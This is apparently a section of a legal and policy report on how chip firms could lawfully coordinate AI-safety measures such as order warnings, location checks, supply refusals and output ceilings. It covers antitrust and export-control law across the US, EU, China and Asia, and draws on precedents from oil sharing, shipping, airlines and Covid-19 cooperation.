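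Nvidia may also not be free to tell its partners what it promised under the secret conditions, so TSMC or Samsung could sign the agreement without knowing that one of its terms would put Nvidia in breach of them.

The refusal to supply (term C) would have fairly little effect on buyers inside China, because US law already keeps the best accelerators from them. It would matter more to Chinese companies that use data centres abroad. The coalition could therefore leave sales to China out of term C and rely on export controls instead. This would reduce its legal exposure, but if the US relaxed the controls, Chinese developers could buy chips without any safety evaluation.

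Even the common location check (term B) could meet resistance. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia links China's public questions about the H20 to American proposals for mandatory chip features, and says they discouraged customers from buying it. Nvidia denies that the H20 has any built-in vulnerability. The firms could not make the same denial about a location check, because it would have to report where a chip is.

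### Export controls that already bind the firms

Chip firms outside the United States already withhold products from China because governments tell them to. Much of this is due to the US foreign direct product rule, which can extend US export law to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule applies only to particular products, buyers and destinations, but all advanced chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American equipment.

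In May 2020 the United States targeted Huawei with a version of the rule, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from the company. Later versions cover AI accelerators going to China and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, which extends the rule to Samsung and SK Hynix.

ASML needs export licences from the Dutch government. It says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). Since September 2023 it has also needed a Dutch licence for its more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. The Netherlands added two older models a year later, and ASML then applied for those licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

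The US Congress may soon go further. In April 2026 Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which targets chipmaking equipment that China cannot build itself. According to FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), a summary by a group that supports the bill, the Netherlands, Japan and other allies would have 150 days to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology.

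The proposed MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026). That is more than twice the largest fine the European Commission could impose on the company. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Early in December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress to object, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten was seeking European support (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

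The objections led negotiators to soften the rules on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. None of the three is law yet. According to Faisal, one of the other two would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation accelerators to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

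The tracking requirement would impose by law much of what term B requires by agreement. Nvidia would add the feature because the Commerce Department required it, without promising anything to TSMC or Samsung. Nvidia has already taken a step in this direction alone, announcing on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track its processors for US government audits.

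In June 2026 Taiwan's government was still considering curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with the United States, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was not then a crime in Taiwan, and its leaders were uneasy about restricting the industry behind the world's fifth-largest stock market.

### How China could respond

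China has many ways to pressure the firms. TSMC has factories in Nanjing and Shanghai, Samsung has one in Xi'an and SK Hynix has one in Wuxi. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

China's antimonopoly law applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. It bans joint boycotts and agreements between competitors to limit output. Since 2022 it has expressly covered companies that help others reach such an agreement, which could include ASML. The law allows exemptions for public purposes such as disaster relief, so the firms could argue that they were preventing an AI disaster. But a Chinese official would probably see a group of foreign companies deciding which Chinese developers may have chips. In 2018 Chinese authorities visited the offices of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to investigate memory prices, though they are not known to have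 imposed a penalty.

China's blocking rules, which its commerce ministry issued in January 2021, cover foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing business with companies in a third country. The ministry can forbid compliance with such a law, and a Chinese company can sue a firm that complies anyway. The rules would cover the MATCH Act, because it is an American law that would stop a Dutch company from selling to a Chinese one. They would not cover the sample agreement, which is a private contract that no foreign law requires.

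China's countersanctions law of June 2021 is broader. If people or organisations help to make or carry out another country's discriminatory measures against China, the government can freeze their assets, refuse them visas and ban others from dealing with them. The law also lets Chinese victims sue anyone who carries out the measures. A further clause covers foreign organisations that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It does not require a foreign government's measure, so China could apply it to a private coalition.

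A fourth tool, the commerce ministry's list of "unreliable entities", may fit term C best. The list includes foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese ones or discriminate against them, and the ministry can ban a listed company from trading with China or investing there. In February 2025 it listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after investigating whether the company had boycotted cotton from Xinjiang. A refusal to sell chips to a Chinese developer that rejects a foreign safety test would look similar.

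China would have to consider the harm to its own industry before using any of these powers. Its chipmakers cannot replace ASML's machines, and its electronics manufacturers buy large amounts of Korean memory. Nvidia is an easier target because Huawei sells competing accelerators and the Chinese government already encourages customers to buy from domestic suppliers.

### The EU blocking statute

The EU has had its own blocking law since 1996. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, stops European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies recover losses caused by them. The annex includes US sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran but no US export controls on chips, so ASML can obey the foreign direct product rule without breaking the blocking law.

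The statute also has no bearing on a US antitrust exemption, which gives companies nothing to obey.

If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the European Commission could add it to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected. US law would then forbid ASML to sell certain machines to China, while EU law would forbid it to comply with the US ban. ASML could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the ban on the ground that disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests. When the EU updated the annex in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they cared more about access to the American market.

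### Why an order is safer than an agreement

Suppose Samsung stops selling high-bandwidth memory to any buyer, in any country, who rejects a safety evaluation. The legal consequences depend heavily on who decided to stop the sales.

If Samsung and SK Hynix agreed on an AI safety measure, they would have to defend the agreement under Korean, European and perhaps Chinese law. If the South Korean government instead ordered each company to adopt the measure, there would be no agreement to defend, even if both companies behaved identically. The Korea Fair Trade Commission would also have little reason to punish a company for obeying another part of the same government.

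A company's own government is the best one to give the order, because an American court would then more readily accept the defence of foreign compulsion. A US order to Samsung would also avoid an agreement between competitors, but it could trigger China's blocking rules, and South Korea might object, as the Netherlands has over ASML.

The table gives a rough estimate of Samsung's legal risk in each case. The estimates are based on the rules described above because no authority has ruled on a restriction like this one.

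| Law | Samsung agrees on it with SK Hynix | South Korea orders it | The United States orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean competition law | High | Very low | Low |
| EU competition law | High | Low | Low |
| Chinese antimonopoly law | High | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Chinese blocking rules | Very low | Low | High |
| Chinese countersanctions law | Moderate | Moderate | High |

A government order protects companies from competition law only for the conduct it requires. The government should therefore address the order to each company separately and specify the products and buyers, so that the companies have nothing left to settle among themselves. The Dutch licensing rules, for example, name particular types of machine, so they would not protect an agreement between ASML and Tokyo Electron to withhold older equipment as well.

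The companies could still ask for the order together. US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying of the American government, even when the companies want a rule that restricts competition. The protection is less clear for lobbying foreign governments, and it does not cover an agreement to start restricting supply before the rule exists.

However, government orders are harder to get than company signatures. Samsung and SK Hynix could sign a contract in a week, while Taiwan's leaders have hesitated even over curbs that the US government wants. A worldwide restriction would also need orders from several governments, each of which would have to explain to its voters why a profitable industry should sell less.

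### A ceiling during a memory shortage

Governments would find the ceiling on accelerators (term D) especially hard to order in 2026 because memory chips are already scarce. AI data centres are buying memory faster than manufacturers can make it, and the shortage has raised the prices of phones and laptops. Wang (2026), in *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market*, called the shortage historic.

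In early July SEMI, a chip industry trade association, asked the Trump administration not to intervene in the memory market, arguing that steering prices or production capacity would make the shortage worse (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). SEMI wanted the government to extend tax breaks for American production and leave companies free to sign long-term supply contracts. It also proposed tax credits for consumers to offset higher phone and laptop prices.

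A ceiling would hurt AI developers and cloud companies most, since they already depend on fully booked production lines at TSMC. Other memory buyers could benefit. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so if Nvidia needed less of it, Samsung and SK Hynix could switch some production back to memory chips for phones and laptops, which might lower their prices.

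A ceiling on accelerators would not oblige memory producers to switch their lines to ordinary memory, and they might earn more by leaving the lines idle. If ordinary memory stayed scarce after two of the three main producers had signed an agreement to limit accelerators, competition authorities would suspect that they had agreed to limit memory too. Customers suing for damages would also quote the letter in which SEMI, the industry's own association, warned that interfering with capacity makes a shortage worse.

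## Past attempts to exempt the same agreement in several countries

Chip firms that cannot get orders from several governments could ask those governments to exempt their agreement instead. Since the 1970s, American and European authorities have each relaxed competition law for oil companies, shipping lines, airlines and suppliers of medicines. The oil scheme is the best model for the chip firms, because governments agreed on it in a treaty before both sides gave the companies binding protection. The shipping case is more of a warning, because the lines' American and European exemptions did not match and the European Commission fined the lines €273 million.

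### Oil sharing

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, industrial countries signed a treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, and set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris to run it. They promised to hold oil reserves and to share oil if supplies fell by 7% or more. The governments needed help from the oil companies, which had the tankers and knew where the oil was. Rival companies would have to exchange confidential data and redirect cargoes together. According to the IEA's history, the companies delayed joining some early preparations until Washington and Brussels had dealt with the antitrust risk. The GAO, the US government's auditor, reported that the companies also helped member countries develop systems for tracking crude oil costs and import prices.

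The United States first gave the companies temporary antitrust protection in April 1975 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. In December 1975 Congress replaced that protection with section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. The present text, *International voluntary agreements* in the U.S. Code, gives a company a defence to any civil or criminal antitrust case, federal or state, over what it does to develop or carry out an approved plan. The defence doesn't stop a customer from suing, but it should defeat the claim.

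The section also gives companies a defence to breach-of-contract claims if they broke the contract mainly because they were carrying out an approved plan during an emergency. The Schiff-Banks bill has no such defence. Chip firms would need one, because some of the buyers they refused to supply would already have signed contracts for accelerators.

Oil companies have a lighter burden of proof than firms do under the Schiff-Banks bill. An oil company has to show that its action was in the approved plan or within the plan's reasonable contemplation, and that it followed the rules. A plaintiff who claims that the real purpose was to injure competition has to prove it. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the firm has to prove that its purpose was exclusively safety.

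In return, the oil companies accept far more supervision. The Attorney General must approve each plan after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, and can revoke it at any time, with effect from then on. Congress has 90 days to reject certain new plans for sharing oil. Every meeting must have a full-time federal employee present and a full record, word for word where practicable. The defence covers oil sharing only after the President determines that the treaty requires it. This coverage lasts up to 90 days at a time, and the President can renew it.

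The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) contains the detailed rules for the American companies:

- Outside an emergency, they normally give 14 days' notice of a meeting, with the agenda and expected participants.
- They keep records for five years, including internal documents about the meetings.
- The department or the IEA combines confidential figures before other companies see them, unless officials decide that company-level data are necessary.
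- Oil company staff who help the IEA run the sharing system may not take rivals' confidential data back to their employers, except where the procedures require it.

In a declared emergency the companies can act together first and report afterwards, normally within 72 hours of the end of that week.

#### From a letter to an exemption in Europe

The European Commission at first gave only a comfort letter, in which its director general for competition, Mr Schlieder, told the IEA in 1976 that the planned cooperation was not in itself incompatible with the competition rules, provided the companies met certain conditions. By the early 1980s the companies worried that the letter would not protect them if a member state or a private party took them to court, so they applied for a formal exemption. The Commission granted it in December 1983, in Decision 83/671/EEC. The exemption was for ten years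 and, unlike the letter, bound national courts. In February 1994 the Commission extended it for another ten years. EU competition officials also monitored the meetings.

The extension expired at about the time Regulation 1/2003 ended individual exemptions. There is no sign of a later decision for the oil companies, so they presumably now judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). They have a fairly strong case, since they are helping to carry out a treaty and officials can still observe them doing so. The Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2025) announced two meetings in Paris that November, open to American antitrust officials, committees of Congress and the European Commission.

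#### How well the protection worked

Governments have never triggered the sharing system. They found it simpler to release oil from reserves, which they did together five times between 1991 and 2022, according to the research alliance EERA. In March 2026 they agreed to release about 400 million barrels more, according to CDE Almería's *Commission and IEA take stock of oil markets*. The exemptions have therefore never had to protect companies dividing scarce oil among countries, the activity most like a ceiling on accelerators.

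Congress had written the statutory defence for oil sharing, and it still did not cover advice on releasing reserves after the IEA adopted that approach in 1984. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the IEA therefore could not ask American companies for their views on its release plan. Congress did not fix this until 1998. *Supplement to Volumes I, II & III* (Bamberger, 2004), a history by the IEA's former legal counsel, attributes the delay to disputes over unrelated amendments. In October 1998, the European Commission needed only a letter to confirm that its own exemption covered reserve releases.

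The defence also had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse from September 1997 to June 1998. The Department of Energy's notice *International Energy Agency Meeting* (1998), published that May, stated that an industry meeting planned for the following week would go ahead only if Congress restored the defence in time. A chip exemption with an expiry date could lapse in the same way and leave firms unprotected, perhaps during a dispute with a buyer they had refused.

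The treaty also did not produce matching exemptions in every member country. It required members to pass any laws needed to carry it out, but its general clause on implementation does not mention competition law. In 1980, a British MP asked how the scheme would work under the Sherman Act, and the energy secretary replied that the act was a matter for the United States (Hansard, 1980). Japan was a member by then and South Korea joined in 2002, but there is no sign that either country's competition authority issued its own exemption.

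Taiwan could not join the oil scheme, because the treaty text that Bamberger reprints admits only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies to which Taiwan does not belong. An oil scheme could work without Taiwan, but a chip scheme that excluded it would leave out TSMC's home government.

### Shipping across the Atlantic

Shipping lines have fixed prices since the nineteenth century in groups called conferences. The US Shipping Act of 1984 lets them file their agreement with a regulator, the Federal Maritime Commission. The agreement normally takes effect after 45 days unless the regulator asks for more information or gets a court to stop it. The lines are then immune from antitrust suits over the agreement, although a customer can still complain to the regulator, which can award compensation. The regulator also receives minutes of many of their meetings. In 1986 the EU exempted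 conferences as a class, so lines sailing between the US and Europe had exemptions in both places.

The European exemption was narrower than the lines hoped. In the Trans-Atlantic Agreement of 1992, the main transatlantic lines agreed to leave part of the space on their ships unused. Although the exemption allowed conferences to regulate capacity, the Commission decided in 1994 that it did not cover keeping space empty to raise prices. The General Court largely upheld the decision in 2002. Of the four precedents, this is the closest to the ceiling on accelerators (term D).

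The shipping lines had meanwhile replaced their earlier pact with the Trans-Atlantic Conference Agreement (TACA), which set prices for the sea crossing and for moving containers by road or rail within Europe. American law expressly gave antitrust immunity to price fixing on inland transport abroad, including in Europe, but the EU's exemption did not cover transport beyond the port.

In September 1998 the Commission condemned the inland prices. It also fined 15 lines a total of €273 million for abusing a dominant position that they held together. The Commission found that they had restricted members' individual contracts with customers and had induced potential rivals to join the conference. P&O Nedlloyd received the largest fine, about €41 million. Three South Korean lines were fined about €53 million between them, and Japan's NYK about €21 million.

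The General Court annulled all the fines in September 2003. It annulled some because the Commission had not properly proved that the lines induced rivals to join, and much of the rest because the lines had notified their practices to the Commission, which under the old rules could protect them from fines. The court left most of the findings against the agreement in place, including the ban on joint inland prices, so the lines could not go back to it. Chip firms could not count on the same protection from fines, because that notification system ended in 2004.

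European support for the exemption was already weakening. *Major Events and Policy Issues in EC Competition Law, 2002-03 (Part 2)* (Ratliff, 2004) lists a review of the conference exemption among the main policy issues of the time. In 2006 EU governments voted to abolish it, and from October 2008 conferences serving Europe had to stop fixing prices there. A separate EU exemption, for lines that share ships without fixing prices, expired in April 2024. The United States still gives immunity to agreements that the lines file. Japan and South Korea also have shipping exemptions, although lines can easily fall outside one, as the Korean fines of 2022 show.

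### Airline alliances

Airlines from different countries often sell seats on each other's flights. In the closest alliances, they also set fares and schedules together and share the revenue from a route, so they no longer care whose plane a passenger takes. Such an agreement between competitors would ordinarily be a cartel. The US Department of Transportation can give them immunity from antitrust law, including from private suits, if it finds that the public benefits justify it.

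In practice the department grants immunity only if the airline's home country has an "open skies" agreement with the United States, which lets airlines from either side fly any route between the two countries. It gave its first immunity of this kind to KLM and Northwest in January 1993, a few months after the Netherlands signed such an agreement. Immunity became a reward that the United States could offer other governments for opening their markets.

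The European Commission has no power to grant equivalent immunity. It investigates the alliances under Article 101 and can close a case if the airlines make binding commitments. British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia applied for US immunity in August 2008, and the Commission and the US Department of Transportation finished their reviews within a week of each other in July 2010. The Commission accepted the airlines' promise to give competitors take-off and landing slots at London airports for flights to New York, Boston, Dallas and Miami. The Department of Transportation required four pairs of slots at Heathrow. Members of the other two large alliances made commitments to the Commission in 2013 and 2015.

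The close timing resulted from planned cooperation. Under the competition annex to the air transport agreement that the EU and the United States signed in 2007, the Commission and the department consult each other about alliances. In 2010 they published a joint study of how each assesses the effects on passengers. But each still made its own decisions. A commitment decision does not declare an alliance lawful, so a passenger or rival can still sue in a European court over conduct that is immune in the United States.

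Asian governments also approved some of these arrangements. Japan's transport ministry approved United's alliance with All Nippon Airways and American's with Japan Airlines in October 2010, as Japan and the United States were concluding an open-skies agreement, and the US immunity followed in November. South Korea's transport ministry approved a joint venture between Delta and Korean Air in 2018. These are the best examples of the same agreement being exempted in both the United States and an Asian country. But the ministries acted under aviation laws, and neither Japan nor South Korea has a similar law for chips.

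A transport regulator may favor airlines when it decides on exemptions. In 2009 the US Justice Department objected to parts of an antitrust immunity request from United, Continental and their partners, arguing that it would harm competition on some routes. The Department of Transportation granted most of what the airlines wanted. A trade ministry or an AI safety agency with the power to exempt chip firms might be just as sympathetic to its own industry.

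Alliances also have to adapt when governments change their policies or borders. The commitments on London flights expired in 2020, after Britain had left the EU, and the British competition authority had to order the airlines to continue them. In September 2025, the Department of Transportation ordered an end to the immunity of Delta and Aeromexico because it objected to something outside their agreement, Mexico's treatment of airlines at Mexico City's airport. An appeals court suspended that order two months later.

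### Covid-19

In March 2020 hospitals were running short of masks and of drugs for patients on ventilators. The US antitrust agencies promised to answer questions about emergency cooperation within seven days. On 4 April the Justice Department issued a business review letter, the US equivalent of a comfort letter, to five distributors of medical supplies that were working with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Four days later the European Commission sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers. Both letters came within four weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic.

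The drug makers wanted to share information on stocks, production capacity and expected demand, so that they would not all switch to the same medicine and leave hospitals short of another. The Commission required them to let any willing producer join, keep minutes, share only the information they needed and not discuss prices. Its comfort letter to them was the first of this kind since the 2004 reform. In October 2022 the Commission withdrew the temporary policy under which it had issued the letter and adopted its current system of informal guidance.

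Neither letter stopped customers from suing. For stronger protection, FEMA used the Defense Production Act, which had first covered the oil companies in 1975. In August 2020 it published an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies plan together. Officials ran the meetings, and participants had a statutory defence to antitrust claims. The agreement took about four months longer than the first letter.

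This is weaker evidence for coordinated exemptions than the other cases, because the American and European authorities approved different agreements. In April the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, publicly accepted that rivals might need to cooperate to keep essential goods available. The Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese authorities belong to it, but there is no sign that any of them issued a letter matching the American or European one.

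Only one of the American letters came close to endorsing a cut in supply. In May 2020 the Justice Department said it would not challenge plans by pork producers to share information about killing pigs they could not sell. Outbreaks had closed slaughterhouses, so those pigs could not have become food. Chip firms could not make that argument about accelerators that TSMC could make and Nvidia could sell.

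### Which parts would work for chips

| | Oil sharing | TACA | Airline alliances | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty first | Yes | No | Yes, open-skies agreements | No |
| Officials at meetings | Yes, American and European | Not routinely; minutes to the US regulator | Not routinely | Yes in the FEMA scheme; minutes for the Commission's |
| Private suits barred | In effect, under the US defence and the EU exemption | US: yes. EU: only within the class exemption | US: yes. EU: no | Not by letters; the FEMA scheme gave a defence |
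| Time to approve | US: 5 months for temporary cover, 13 for the statute. EU: 2 years for a letter, 9 for an exemption | US: normally 45 days. EU: no individual exemption | About 2 years for British Airways and American | Days or weeks for letters, months for the FEMA scheme |
| Asian authorities | Governments joined the treaty; no sign of exemptions | Separate national exemptions | Transport ministries in Japan and South Korea | No sign of matching letters |

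The times for oil run from the signing of the treaty in November 1974.

Most of the oil scheme's safeguards could also work for warnings about suspicious orders (term A). Officials from each country could attend the meetings, and staff who handle the warnings could be barred from passing details to colleagues in sales. Combining figures would work less well because the memory market has so few firms. If Samsung and SK Hynix are the only two contributors and an official publishes their total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. An independent body would have to withhold the total as well as the individual figures.

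For the common location check (term B), a quick letter like those authorities issued in 2020 might be enough. The check need not reduce the supply of chips, and it would fit well with the Commission's conditions for the drug makers, which let any manufacturer join and barred discussion of prices. However, officials would have less reason to hurry than they did in the pandemic. The firms could start with letters and ask for binding protection later, as the oil companies did in Europe. In the meantime they would risk private suits, and in the EU they could now get a binding decision only if the Commission chose to make one.

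Regulators worried that airline partners would use their control of busy airports to keep other airlines out, so they made the partners give up slots. In chips, the scarce resource is production capacity, especially TSMC's advanced packaging. Authorities could allow the refusal to supply (term C) on condition that the coalition reserves some of this capacity for AMD and for small developers that pass the safety evaluation. This would answer part of the complaint that the large firms were shutting out rivals, but it would not help a buyer who refused to be evaluated.

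The ceiling on output (term D) fits none of these precedents well. The chip firms would be creating a shortage, whereas the oil companies would have been responding to one that someone else had caused, and customers in the worst-hit countries would have gained from sharing. The American oil agreement does let companies alter production in an emergency, and expressly mentions decreasing it, but only to carry out the allocation programme after the President has declared the emergency. The companies also cannot start new measures once the emergency ends, while a ceiling on accelerators might last for years.

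Governments could also measure when oil sharing might be necessary, using a 7% shortfall in supply. There is no agreed measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe, or formula for how many accelerators the world should make at a given level of risk. If governments agreed on both and fixed each buyer's share, the firms would have much less to decide among themselves. Otherwise, an exemption for the ceiling would leave the firms to decide how large a shortage to cause and who should bear it.

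Taiwan can make bilateral agreements despite its exclusion from most treaties. It has had an open-skies agreement with the United States since 1997, signed through the offices the two sides use in place of embassies. A chip agreement could use the same method, with Taiwan making parallel arrangements with the United States, Japan and South Korea instead of joining a single treaty. An arrangement with the EU would be harder, because the EU could not promise a binding exemption even to a government it fully recognised.

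## Designs for a reciprocal or coordinated exemption

Governments could protect an agreement among chip firms in at least six ways:

1. An open US exemption. Congress lifts American antitrust law for a type of agreement, and firms of any nationality may use the exemption.
2. A reciprocal exemption. Congress does the same, but a foreign firm qualifies only if its home country treats American firms equally well.
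3. Parallel authorisations. Each authority approves the same agreement by formal decision under its existing law.
4. Coordinated comfort letters. Each authority writes that it does not intend to act, at about the same time and on the same conditions.
5. Mutual recognition. One authority examines and approves the agreement, and the others accept its decision.
6. A treaty with orders. Governments agree on a measure, and each orders its own firms to carry it out.

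The Schiff-Banks bill belongs to the first type, since the U.S. Senate text has no condition about foreign governments. The other five designs require something of a foreign government, though a reciprocal exemption can require very little.

### What reciprocity would demand

American law already contains a reciprocity clause, in a statute that Congress passed in 1984 to encourage joint research. Under the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, courts must judge a joint venture by the rule of reason. If the firms also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who later wins a case against them recovers the actual loss, plus interest and costs, instead of three times the loss.

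When Congress extended the statute to joint production in 1993, it set two conditions for the limit on damages to cover such production (15 U.S.C. § 4306, reproduced in Justia 2015). The main factories must be in the United States. Each party, and anyone who controls a party, must also be American or come from a country whose antitrust treatment of production ventures is "no less favorable to United States persons than to such country's domestic persons".

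The second condition demands equal treatment, which is less than a matching exemption. A country that banned every production venture would pass, as long as it banned its own companies' ventures too. The competition laws of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU do not reserve their approvals or defences for local companies, so all four would probably pass today without changing anything. (The clause refers to a "country", so a new version should name the EU expressly, because ASML answers to EU law as well as Dutch law.)

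The condition about factories is much harder to meet. Suppose TSMC and Samsung jointly made the tamper-proof security chips that the common location check (term B) needs. The firms would probably qualify for the limit on damages if they made the chips in Texas, but not if they made them in Taiwan, no matter how well Taiwan treated American companies. If Congress copied both conditions into a chip exemption, the exemption would exclude most of what the foreign firms do.

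Congress could also write a stricter clause that protects foreign firms only if their home countries exempt the same conduct. Taiwan would then need a statute that expressly overrides its ban on concerted action. South Korea would need one specific enough to satisfy its Supreme Court's narrow reading of Article 116, and Japan would need a special law like the one for regional banks and buses.

The EU could not copy the American exemption, but it could partly replace it with a block exemption, a regulation that applies Article 101(3) to a category of agreements and binds national courts. A 1971 regulation already lets the European Commission issue block exemptions for agreements on standards, research and specialisation. The location check might fit under standards. Warnings about suspicious orders (term A) fit none of these categories, so the member states' governments would first have to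 widen the Commission's power. In either case, the Commission would need to be confident that such agreements normally meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

A strict reciprocity clause would also give the United States less leverage than it had in aviation, because foreign airlines wanted the immunity, while with chips the United States would be asking for help. If the Dutch government refused to match the exemption, ASML would lose its American protection and probably leave the coalition, which could not get EUV machines from anyone else. The clause would then punish ASML for its government's decision and damage the agreement it was meant to support.

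### What competition authorities can promise each other

Competition authorities have cooperated under formal agreements for decades. The United States and the European Commission signed theirs in 1991. Each side tells the other about cases that affect its important interests, shares what information it lawfully can, coordinates related investigations and considers the other's interests before it acts. In 1994, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign because the Commission had exceeded its powers, and the member states' governments had to approve the agreement the next year.

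A second EU-US agreement, from 1998, comes closest to letting one competition authority defer to the other. If conduct takes place mainly in the other side's territory and mainly harms consumers there, an authority will normally suspend its own case while the other investigates. But this applies when the other authority is acting against the conduct, not when it has approved it. The first authority can also reopen its case later.

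The US-Japan agreement of 1999 has similar rules on notification, coordination and comity. The US-Korea memorandum of 2015 is looser because the agencies signed it themselves and did not make it legally binding. The EU also has agreements with Japan and South Korea. None of these documents changes either side's existing law or allows one authority to waive another's.

Taiwan has fewer formal arrangements. In 2015 it signed a memorandum on competition law with Japan, through the associations the two use in place of embassies, but it has no known general agreement with the American or European authorities. Taiwanese officials attend the OECD's competition committee, where they regularly meet their counterparts.

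Confidentiality is the largest practical obstacle to a coordinated review, because an authority is usually not allowed to show another authority what a company has told it. The companies can remove this obstacle by signing waivers, as they often do when several authorities review the same merger. With waivers, officials in Brussels, Tokyo, Seoul, Taipei and Washington could compare draft comfort letters and attach the same conditions to them without any new law.

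Parallel authorisations are harder to arrange because only Taiwan and South Korea have a general procedure for firms to apply for them. A coalition that insisted on a formal decision in every jurisdiction would have to wait for legislation.

Mutual recognition would save the firms the most work. The EU and the United States have relied on each other's inspections of medicine factories since 2017. Drug inspectors on both sides look for much the same faults, and their findings about a factory apply to both markets. A competition authority, however, looks for harm to its own market. If the US Justice Department approved a restriction because it would barely affect American buyers, Korean buyers might still pay more.

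An American approval is also unlikely to excuse firms from EU law, since the *Schenker* judgment held that even an Austrian authority's approval could not. A treaty could not easily change this, because the EU's international agreements rank below its founding treaties, which contain Article 101. Authorities could still use each other's factual findings. If Japanese engineers had tested the location check on AMD's chips and found that it worked as well as on Nvidia's, the Commission could use that result without accepting Japan's legal conclusion.

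A treaty under which governments give each firm a separate order avoids most of these difficulties, because firms that obey such orders have made no agreement with each other. The energy-agency model also starts from a treaty, but the oil companies mostly worked together under exemptions. A Dutch order to ASML could fail under the *CIF* judgment, because a national law that requires companies to restrict competition in breach of EU rules cannot be applied. The Netherlands should therefore act through export licensing or leave the order to an EU regulation.

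### Pax Silica as a forum

The governments concerned already meet in Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply chains behind AI. In December 2025, seven countries signed its founding declaration, which Singapore's digital ministry calls non-binding (MDDI, 2025). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed by late January, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* includes the Netherlands in its list of members as of April. The Netherlands had taken part from the start but did not formally sign until June.

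| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| By late January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| By April 2026 | Greece, India, Philippines, Sweden |
| June 2026 | EU, Netherlands, Germany and several others |

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June. According to Government.nl (2026), the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington the same week and said that membership would strengthen the country's trading position. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives the total after the June summit as 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

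Taiwan is unusual in that count because it has not signed the declaration. In January it and the United States endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Focus Taiwan (2026) described it in June as a "non-signatory participant", represented at the summit by its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou. Taiwan is better placed here than in the International Energy Agency's oil scheme, which excludes it.

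The declaration, which is attached to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), mentions neither competition law nor AI safety. The phrase "fair competition" appears once, in a passage about non-market practices, overcapacity and dumping, which are common complaints about China. The closest the declaration comes to AI safety is a line calling "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* concludes that the declaration neither creates nor removes any legal instrument.

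Later documents have not filled these gaps. In June about three dozen countries signed a separate declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On 15 November ten countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. It sets up five working groups, including ones on supply-chain cooperation and technology security, but does not specify how they will be implemented, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out. The Chinese outlet 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) noted that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies, and relayed a Financial Times report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European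 Commission would sign within days, although some EU members feared it would limit their freedom to regulate.

Pax Silica could still help with the milder half of the sample agreement. Diverted shipments are a technology security issue even for a government that dislikes AI regulation, so the technology security working group could discuss the warnings and the location check. The US State Department has also invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify cargo cryptographically and compare manifests with customs records. If the system is built, officials could use it to check whether a suspicious order ended up where the buyer said it would.

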